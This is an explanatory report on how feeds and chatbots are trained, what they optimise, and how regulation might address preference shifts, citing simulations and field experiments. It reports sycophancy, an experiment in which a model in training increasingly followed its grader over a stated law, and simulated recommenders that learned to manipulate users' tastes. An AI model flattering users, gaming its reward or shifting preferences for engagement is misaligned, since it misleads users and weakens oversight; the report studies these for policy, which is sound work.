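# Regulating what AI systems are trained to optimise when they shape user preferences

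## Objectives, feedback signals and adaptation, and how they differ from outputs

Social media feeds, general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots (chatbots that people use for a continuing emotional relationship) all learn from their users. Feed operators collect clicks and viewing times, and chatbot developers collect ratings and choices between answers. The companies use these data to shape what their systems show or say next, which can change what people want. Lawmakers who worry about such changes can regulate the posts and replies. They can also regulate what a company built its system to maximise, the data the system learns from and how it changes after release.

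An output is what a system shows or says to a user at one moment, such as a ranked post or a chatbot's reply. The objective is the quantity developers train or tune the system to maximise. A feedback signal is data about users' behaviour or judgement that feeds into the objective, such as clicks, watch time, ratings or survey answers. The adaptation process is how the system changes after release. Many objectives are based on engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits.

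*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system and its user as two coupled machines, each with an internal state and an output. The system's outputs alter the user's state, which includes preferences and attention, and the user's outputs, such as clicks, alter the system's state. In the paper's toy example, watch time equals video quality times attention span, and each new attention span is half the old one plus the quality of the last video. If quality starts at 0.5 and attention at 1, watch time holds steady at 0.5. If quality is then halved, watch time drops immediately to 0.25, then continues to fall towards 0.125 as attention declines. Measuring only the first drop would capture two thirds of the eventual loss. The coefficients are arbitrary, but the example shows why examining single outputs can miss a preference shift, which is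 a change in what a user wants caused by the system's own choices.

### A feed, from signal to ranked post

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), written for policymakers, describes how it works on a large platform in four stages: the platform removes items that break its rules, picks candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items, scores each candidate, and then reorders the list for secondary goals such as variety. The objective mainly affects the scoring stage, while a rule about illegal content applies at the removal stage.

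LinkedIn's feed is a well-documented case. Among the actions its engineers optimise for are "long dwell", which means staying on a post past a set time, and "contribution", which means a like, comment or share. A model predicts how likely the member is to take each action on each candidate post. The system then combines the predictions into one number, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe. The general form is:

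score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the user actions in the formula

X (2026) publishes the same formula for its "For You" feed, with fifteen predicted actions. Blocking, muting or reporting an author carries a negative weight.

Suppose a feed must choose which of two posts to show a user. The platform has asked some users whether posts they saw were "worth my time", and a model predicts how everyone else would answer. The numbers below are invented, but Facebook has weighted comments far above likes, as this example does.

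| | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with like 1, comment 15 | Score after adding "worth my time" at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

Post B scores much higher than post A when the formula has two terms, because B's comments alone add 0.90. Adding the third term puts A ahead, even though neither the posts nor the rules about content have changed.

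The new weight puts A on top only if it is above 1.12, the value at which the posts tie. At 1.00, B still wins by 1.26 to 1.20. A platform could therefore comply with a law requiring it to "take account of" user satisfaction and still show this user the same post. It could also put A on top without any survey, but only by cutting the comment weight from 15 to below 1.

Published weights are easy to misread. X released its working weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link was worth 40 times a like. That figure compares only the coefficients. JOPR's unsigned blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies a predicted probability for one viewer, and that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. If a viewer is predicted to be 100 times more likely to like a post than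 to copy its link, the like still adds 2.5 times as much to the score. A regulator who demands weights should also demand typical probabilities.

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram uses an automated procedure to tune its ranking weights in live experiments against a few top-level metrics. The terms it describes adding to Meta's ranking formulas raised the number of sessions and of daily active users. A feed therefore has at least three quantities to maximise: the accuracy of the prediction models, the score used to sort posts, and the metrics used to tune the weights. "The objective" in a statute could mean any of them. If a law required a "worth my time" term but left daily use as the target, tuning would lower that term's weight whenever doing so raised daily use. This is presumably why Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose the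 metrics by which they judge their product teams, along with input data and weights.

Rules could also apply to feedback signals. Moehring and colleagues place these signals on several scales, including impulsive to deliberative and ambiguous to clear. Likes can be impulsive, since people give them to videos they have barely watched, and comments can be ambiguous, since people also comment on posts they hate. A survey answer takes more thought and is less ambiguous. Even a like can reveal little about the post itself. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram, the predicted probability of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer likes content in general.

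### A chatbot, from rating to reply

A chatbot's objective acts earlier than a feed's, during training, because a chatbot has no list of posts to sort. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. Developers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. The weight given to each signal shapes the result, much as it does in a feed.

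People cannot rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is a model that they train to predict how people would rate an output, and its score then serves to train the chatbot. The usual recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays out, starts from pairs. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

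P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the answers score 2 and 1, the rater has a predicted 73% chance of picking the first. When the rater picks the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to fit the choices. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

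The scores reflect whatever influenced the raters' choices. Raters may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. They also disagree, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling their choices yields no neutral "human preference", only a score that depends on how the developers pooled them. If 60 raters in 100 prefer a flattering answer and 40 prefer a blunt one, the best-fitting scores put the flattering answer ahead by about 0.41, and a chatbot trained on that score alone learns to flatter all 100. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy in April 2025.

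Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, expert spot checks and safety evaluations, then tries the new model on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. User approval can therefore count twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to launch. A legal rule could govern the instructions to raters, the choice and weighting of reward signals, or the tests a model must pass before launch, whereas a rule about the model's replies would apply after all these steps.

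### Four ways a system changes after release

Developers retrain a model by fitting it to newer data and releasing a new version. LinkedIn trained its earlier feed model on three weeks of data and then updated it every day. In online learning, the system updates as interactions come in, with no clear line between versions. Personalisation can leave the model unchanged and vary its input. LinkedIn's newer model reads up to 1,000 of a member's recent post views, with the actions the member took on each, so two members get different feeds from the same model on the same day. Chatbots can be personalised in a similar way through memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations for the model to read in later ones. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

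Some of these forms of adaptation would be harder to audit than others. A retrained model stays fixed while it is in service, so an auditor can test it and keep it on file, but for LinkedIn's feed that period is only a day. With online learning, a test result describes a system that has since changed. To test personalisation and memory, the auditor needs realistic user histories, because a blank account will not show the behaviour in question.

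Staff can also change a system by hand, without any learning. On Instagram, engineers can add a ranking term through a configuration change within hours and reverse it just as quickly. According to one user who follows X's public code, the weight on a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). A law that required prior approval for every change of objective would have to accommodate this pace or define which changes are too small to count.

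None of this requires a feed that plans how to change its users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning that treats a recommender as an agent pursuing long-run reward remains largely experimental. Ordinary retraining already creates a feedback loop, because users can react only to what the feed showed them and their reactions become the next training data. Some users also influence training more than others. Hertel and colleagues note that highly active members dominate LinkedIn's daily data, but have so far seen no sign that this makes the feed worse for other members.

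### Stated, coded and learned objectives

LinkedIn's stated mission is to connect professionals and make them more productive and successful. The key metrics that Hertel and colleagues report for its feed are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Their new model raised the first by 2.10% and the second by 3.52%. Members who spend more time on the feed and comment more may become more productive, but these metrics do not measure whether they do.

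X's engineers removed the hand-written features from their ranking system and left a large neural network to predict from users' histories what each person will reply to or share. Anyone can read the formula in X's published code, but the code doesn't show what makes a post score highly on "reply", because that is in the network's learned parameters. Researchers made a related complaint about the code release in early 2026, before X published the weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), they argued that the release did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

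Chatbots can drift from their stated objective too. To measure this, researchers at OpenAI trained one copy of a model on made-up documents in which the automatic grader used in training rewards one style of writing code while EU law requires another. A second copy got the same documents with the styles swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows whether the model follows the grader or the law. Successive snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of o3, a reasoning model, increasingly followed the grader. The experiment used a fictional law and tested only coding style, so the result is only suggestive for feeds and companions. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that writing a duty into a model's instructions will do much if training rewards something else.

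A company can comply with a rule about stated objectives by editing a document. Enforcing a rule about coded objectives requires access to weights, metrics and reward signals, and enforcing one about learned behaviour requires testing the system.

### Several objectives at once

Referring to "the" objective is also a simplification. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), by a lawyer and an economist, lists sixteen objectives that typically guide how platforms recommend. One is a benchmark, which is to recommend what an independent adviser would. Each of the other fifteen can lead a platform to depart from that benchmark.

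| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

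Engagement, the usual target of critics, is one of the fifteen objectives. X's feed serves several of them. The weighted formula pursues engagement, separate filters remove spam and violent content, and an advertising module runs after ranking. According to JOPR's reading of the code, that module can reorder ordinary posts so that adverts appear only beside suitable ones. A rule limited to the ranking formula would not cover that module. If a law removed engagement terms from the formula, the remaining terms would decide the order, including any that served the platform's own sales.

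An outsider also cannot infer the objective from the design alone. Franck and Peitz treat this "inferential gap" as a problem in its own right. For example, a feed reordered to avoid repetition would look the same whether the platform did it because users are better off with more varied content or because it wanted to protect long-term engagement. Moehring and colleagues observe that a monotonous feed can hold attention today but undermine engagement over the long term.

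## How optimising for feedback can change what people want

If someone watches outrage clips every night, the feed may be showing them clips they don't want, or it may have changed what they want. Lawmakers need to tell the two apart because the remedies differ. Better feedback signals, such as surveys, can correct the first problem but do less about the second, because users whose tastes have changed will answer according to their new tastes.

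### Misreading wants that stay fixed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two inconsistent sets of preferences. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 is deliberate and its preferences count as what the user really wants. The user scrolls through items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. The paper calls p "moreishness", the quality that makes potato chips hard to stop eating. After each item, the user remains interested with probability q. Items are worth v on average until that interest runs out, and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

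A session therefore has a stretch that the user wants, followed by an overrun that lasts as long as impulse does:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether. The table applies the formulas to invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Net value to the user |
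|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Better, and not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gains nothing and the other gains 10. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between these users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is all a platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero value. If the platform increases moreishness a little further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

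Removing the profit motive would not solve the problem, because the platform in this model is already trying to make its users happy. Letting users install someone else's ranking software would not solve it either if that software also relied only on their clicks. But banning everything that appeals to impulse would go too far, because in another version of the model, items that make people want more are also more valuable, and engagement and value can rise together up to a point. All of this is theory, and it leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what people want later.

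Users can try to correct a misreading themselves, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what that takes. Suppose a user watches tempting videos for ten minutes each and videos she values for four. A feed that maximises viewing time will keep choosing the tempting ones unless she refuses them more than 60% of the time, and each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now. Shirali proves that the effort is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for the user, greatly reduces how far ahead they must plan. This is an argument for requiring feeds to offer a "not interested" button and act on it, although Shirali's result is also purely theoretical.

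### Ten sessions of calm or outrage

Now suppose what the user wants can change. A feed shows one clip per session. The user clicks calm clips with a constant probability of 0.5. The probability of clicking an outrage clip starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time one is shown, up to 0.9. These numbers are also invented.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
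| Calm every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Outrage every time | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

A system that optimises for clicks one session ahead shows calm clips and gets 5.0 clicks over ten sessions. One that optimises ten sessions ahead shows outrage clips and gets 6.9. The two plans get the same number of clicks over five sessions, and outrage gets more over any longer period. By the user's starting tastes, ten outrage clips are worth only 3.0, compared with 5.0 for ten calm clips. The longer horizon therefore gains the company 1.9 clicks but gives the user 2.0 less of what they originally wanted.

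A short horizon is not a complete safeguard. If the one-session system sometimes tries other clips at random, three outrage clips are enough to raise the probability to 0.6. From then on, outrage is the best choice even when only the next session counts, so the system comes to favour it without any planning.

### When a system has an incentive to influence opinion

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent a system as a diagram whose arrows show what its decision affects and what affects the quantity it maximises. They prove that the diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to that quantity. A feed that maximises clicks can therefore have an incentive to influence opinion only if its posts affect opinion and opinion affects clicks.

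If both are there, the incentive is possible but not certain. The formal test is whether the best plan would score differently if the variable had the value it would take under a different decision. In the example, the outrage plan gets 6.9 clicks. The same clips would get 3.0 from a user whose tastes had stayed where calm clips leave them, so the ten-session system has an incentive to shift tastes. If the taste for outrage stopped rising at 0.4, the arrows would be the same, but calm clips would be the best plan and the incentive would vanish. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure how strong an incentive is.

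A regulator could apply the condition without seeing any ranking weights. But almost any feed that maximises clicks over a period will meet it, so the condition is more useful for ruling out a problem with a design than for establishing one.

It also suggests a remedy. Designers can do little about how posts affect opinion, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observe in an earlier version of the work, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, but they can change the objective. They could reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user, instead of the clicks it gets. In the example, outrage would then score 3.0 and calm 5.0, so even the ten-session system would show calm clips.

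The remedy depends on where the model of the user comes from. Developers usually fit such models to past clicks, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that a change in how people react to posts would then change the predicted clicks. This can bring the incentive back, and daily retraining, which LinkedIn has used, makes that more likely. A frozen model, however, can't adapt when users' interests change for other reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed, and whom a frozen model would keep serving badly. A law that required frozen models would have to set dates for refreshing them, and each refresh would let in any shift the feed had caused since the last one.

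### What learning systems did in simulations

An incentive can exist without a system acting on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if a learning algorithm would not learn to act on it even with ample training, and "revealed" if it would. They are concerned that changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even when the objective stays the same.

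One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and the basic agents almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperated did better over time and were copied more, so agents meant to maximise only immediate reward often ended up giving some of it up for higher reward later. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated most of the time in three of five runs even without the outer loop.

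The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less. With the outer loop, predictions of clicks improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

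Companies also tune real feeds in outer loops. Instagram, for example, automatically adjusts its ranking weights based on sessions and daily users, though the parallel is loose because it does not copy whole models. A law that limited a ranking model to predicting the next click could still leave the longer-run incentive in the tuning.

Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for strategies that appear deliberate, in which a recommender shifts users' opinions to increase later engagement. They call this "user tampering". In their simulation, a Q-learning algorithm makes 30 recommendations to one of five users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a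 probability of 0.75.

The algorithm first tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles. These got few clicks but strengthened the users' taste for left-wing articles, which the algorithm served next. It found a way to exploit every user except the centrist. Anyone checking the outputs during the middle stage would have seen a left-wing reader receiving right-wing articles, which a law promoting diverse viewpoints might encourage.

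Kasirzadeh and Evans also define a system as exploiting tampering when its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations did not affect preferences. Researchers can create that condition in a simulator, but a regulator investigating a live feed can't and would have to rely on a model of the users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and colleagues, tests a remedy in simulation. The researchers trained one recommender without restriction and another with a penalty for shifting users' preferences, then scored both by several versions of those preferences.

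| Tastes used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes as the recommender had shifted them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes users would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowered the score by about 30% on the measure closest to what a company sees. The unrestricted recommender scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' starting tastes. Those scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no auditor would have. With estimated preferences, the unrestricted recommender scored 1.28 by starting tastes and 2.05 by tastes under random recommendations. An auditor using these estimates would have underestimated the problem but still preferred the recommender with the penalty.

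In all these simulations, the researchers assumed that recommendations would shift users' tastes. The results are good evidence of what learning systems do when users can be shifted. Finding out how far real people can be shifted would take experiments on live feeds and chatbots.

### Changed compared with what?

The sums in the ten-session example would be the same if the clips were about jazz instead of outrage. A user who went from clicking 30% of jazz clips to clicking 90% would have acquired a taste and might be grateful for it. Teachers and friends change people's preferences all the time, and so do people's own choices. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, and that the wording of a question can alter the preference it is meant to measure. A law against changing preferences would prohibit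 ordinary influences like these. A narrower law needs a baseline against which a court can judge whether a preference has changed, and a test of which changes are legitimate.

Which option scores higher can depend on whether it is valued by the user's tastes before, during or after viewing. Ten outrage clips are worth 3.0 by the user's starting tastes, 6.9 by their tastes at each moment and 9.0 by their final tastes, while ten calm clips are worth 5.0 by all three. Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a theoretical paper. Ordinary models of decision-making value outcomes with a fixed reward function, but in their model the reward function can change, and the system's actions can help change it. They show that existing training methods may then systematically reward questionable influence.

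According to Kanwal and Tran, learning from demonstrations favours early preferences, feeds favour those of the moment, and training on human ratings favours judgements made after the interaction. A chatbot may therefore have already influenced the people who rate its conversations.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule, which allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every version of the user's preferences. If showing calm clips counts as doing nothing, outrage clips fail because they score 3.0 under one version, compared with 5.0 for calm clips, but jazz clips with the same numbers fail too. Doing nothing always passes, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often.

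Other possible baselines are random recommendations or no recommender at all. Nobody can observe what a particular user would have wanted in either case. An experiment that compares groups of users can estimate the average effect, but not the effect on a particular person. There is also little existing work to draw on. Dean and colleagues found that formal models of how recommenders and users affect each other have mostly been used to predict or control the effects, and less often to monitor them.

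### Users' own standards, or a limit on influence

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) look to what users think of their own preferences to judge whether a change in them is legitimate. A meta-preference is a preference about one's preferences, such as wanting to be less drawn to outrage. A "preference-change preference" is about how a preference forms. Someone might accept a feed that openly suggests new music but object to one that keeps testing what makes them angry. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible change from manipulation, drawing on the view that influence is manipulative if it bypasses people's capacity for reflective choice.

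This approach can distinguish a taste for jazz from a taste for outrage, because a user may welcome one and reject the other. But the answer depends on when the user is asked. After ten sessions, a user who now clicks 90% of outrage clips may approve of the change. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, though people can't easily approve a taste they have yet to discover. Users can more easily answer questions about the method in advance, because they don't need to know where it will lead. But Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on the circumstances and how the choice is presented. They call for research and offer no threshold that a regulator could enforce.

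Kanwal and Tran do offer a formula, which they call "bounded influence". It compares a user's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline:

gap at time t = distance between the expected preferences at time t under the system and under the baseline

A system passes if:

sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ B, and the gap at every time t ≤ δ

B is a budget for total influence, and δ is a cap on influence at each moment. In the ten-session example, let the preference be the probability of clicking an outrage clip and the baseline be the calm feed. The gap between the outrage feed and the calm feed starts at 0, rises by 0.1 a session to 0.6 and stays there. These gaps add up to 3.9, so the outrage feed exceeds the budget if B is 3.

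The formula has several weaknesses as a legal test:

- It ignores direction, so jazz clips with the same numbers also use up 3.9 of the budget.
- It counts a lasting change again in every session. A shift of only 0.1 that lasted 39 sessions would also cost 3.9.
- Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it actually limits the distance from the baseline. With δ at 0.2, a system could move a preference by 0.2 in one jump, and could then go no further however slowly it went.
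- It compares averages. If a feed were equally likely to push a user far to the left or far to the right, the expected preference might not move at all, and the feed would pass. A regulator could avoid this by measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it on users.

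A limit on influence could instead take the form of a penalty in the objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a mathematical model of a feed that is rewarded for engagement and penalised for polarisation, for heavy exposure and for moving opinions away from where they would settle without it. They prove that opinions stay stable if:

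drift penalty + polarisation penalty > (engagement weight)² / (4 × exposure penalty)

Doubling the weight on engagement therefore quadruples the protection needed to meet this condition. If the engagement weight is too high, opinions in the model can grow without limit. A regulator could not copy the inequality directly into a rule, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how opinions change and on knowing where they would settle without the feed.

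Regulators could combine bounded influence with users' own standards. They could use the size of the gap from the baseline to decide which systems to examine, then judge the changes they found by what users had said beforehand about which methods of influence were acceptable. The law would still have to fix the baseline, because a company free to choose its own could name its existing engagement feed and report a gap of zero.

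## What happens when a feed's objective is changed

Researchers have also run experiments on live feeds, but most of the effects they have measured are not changes in preference. A new objective almost by definition changes what people see, and it may also change their attitudes while it runs. To show a lasting change in what people want, researchers would have to find that the change persists after the old ranking is restored, and very few studies have tested for this.

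### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking over posts that people viewed passively. Engineers gave each type of "meaningful social interaction" a point value. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021).

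Facebook's own researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One party in Poland estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. This is the party's account of its own behaviour, but it suggests that a new objective also changes what people write, an effect that experiments on individual users miss.

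Facebook later reversed parts of the change. It stopped boosting political and health posts for the chains of comments and reshares it expected them to set off. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was reluctant to extend the fix to other posts if that meant fewer interactions. Facebook also lowered the weight on the angry reaction in steps, from the equivalent of five likes to zero by September 2020. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, which suggests that Facebook had gained little from weighting the angry reaction.

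The cost of the whole overhaul is harder to estimate. In late 2017 Facebook had already begun showing fewer viral videos, which by its own estimate cut use by 50 million hours a day, or about 5%. Its revenue still grew by 37% in 2018, but nobody can say how much it would have grown without the changes.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter (now X) showed people with what those people said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

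The engagement ranking showed users tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier (a standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary). It also showed more partisan tweets and more tweets that attacked a political camp, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading these tweets, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side.

Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement ranking increased time on the platform. So for political tweets, higher use did not mean people were getting more of what they said they wanted.

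Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A law that replaced clicks with survey answers could therefore produce calmer but more one-sided feeds. The researchers largely avoided this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks.

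A real platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had already selected about half of these. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit measured preferences at only one point in time, so it is evidence that the feed didn't match what its users wanted, but it doesn't show whether the feed had changed what they wanted.

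In a more recent comparison around an election, an engagement-based feed carried roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the vote and nearly 80% more afterwards (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026). Its users also came to believe that their own networks were more hostile to the other side.

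### Turning the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported results for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not measurably change.

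One possible reason, which Milli and colleagues raise, is that the experiment changed only the participants' feeds, so people who wrote posts still had the old incentives. Another possible reason is that participants had been using the algorithm for years, and turning it off does not undo its earlier effects.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test the second idea because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. The table gives the effects of each switch in percentage points, compared with similar users whose feed stayed the same.

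| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects of switching off is, although that comparison had three times as many people. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other party.

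The asymmetry may come from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news outlets than the chronological feed did. Users switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, so switching back would not have restored their old feeds. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never left chronological order.

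This is the best evidence so far that a feed can have a lasting political effect, but it is indirect. Nobody in the experiment went from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and back. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from the group that moved from algorithmic to chronological, whose members kept following the same accounts. The researchers also acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who keep the default.

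The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the objective. X's algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so some of the effect may come from the larger pool of posts rather than from how X scored them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), a laboratory-style study, has a similar limit because its main experiment measured the combined effect of rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking.

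### Re-ranking feeds from outside

A chronological feed has no objective, so it is only a crude test of what a new one would do. Researchers can instead keep the platform's ranking and add an objective of their own. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) showed how to build such an objective from social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes, and a browser extension later let researchers apply the method to live feeds.

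*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For the last seven days, a browser extension moved flagged posts down in some feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%, and added flagged posts to other feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

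Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw less of this material ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The range for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effects could be much smaller. Anger and sadness changed while people scrolled but not in the survey afterwards. That survey came a day after the experiment, too early to tell whether the warmth lasted.

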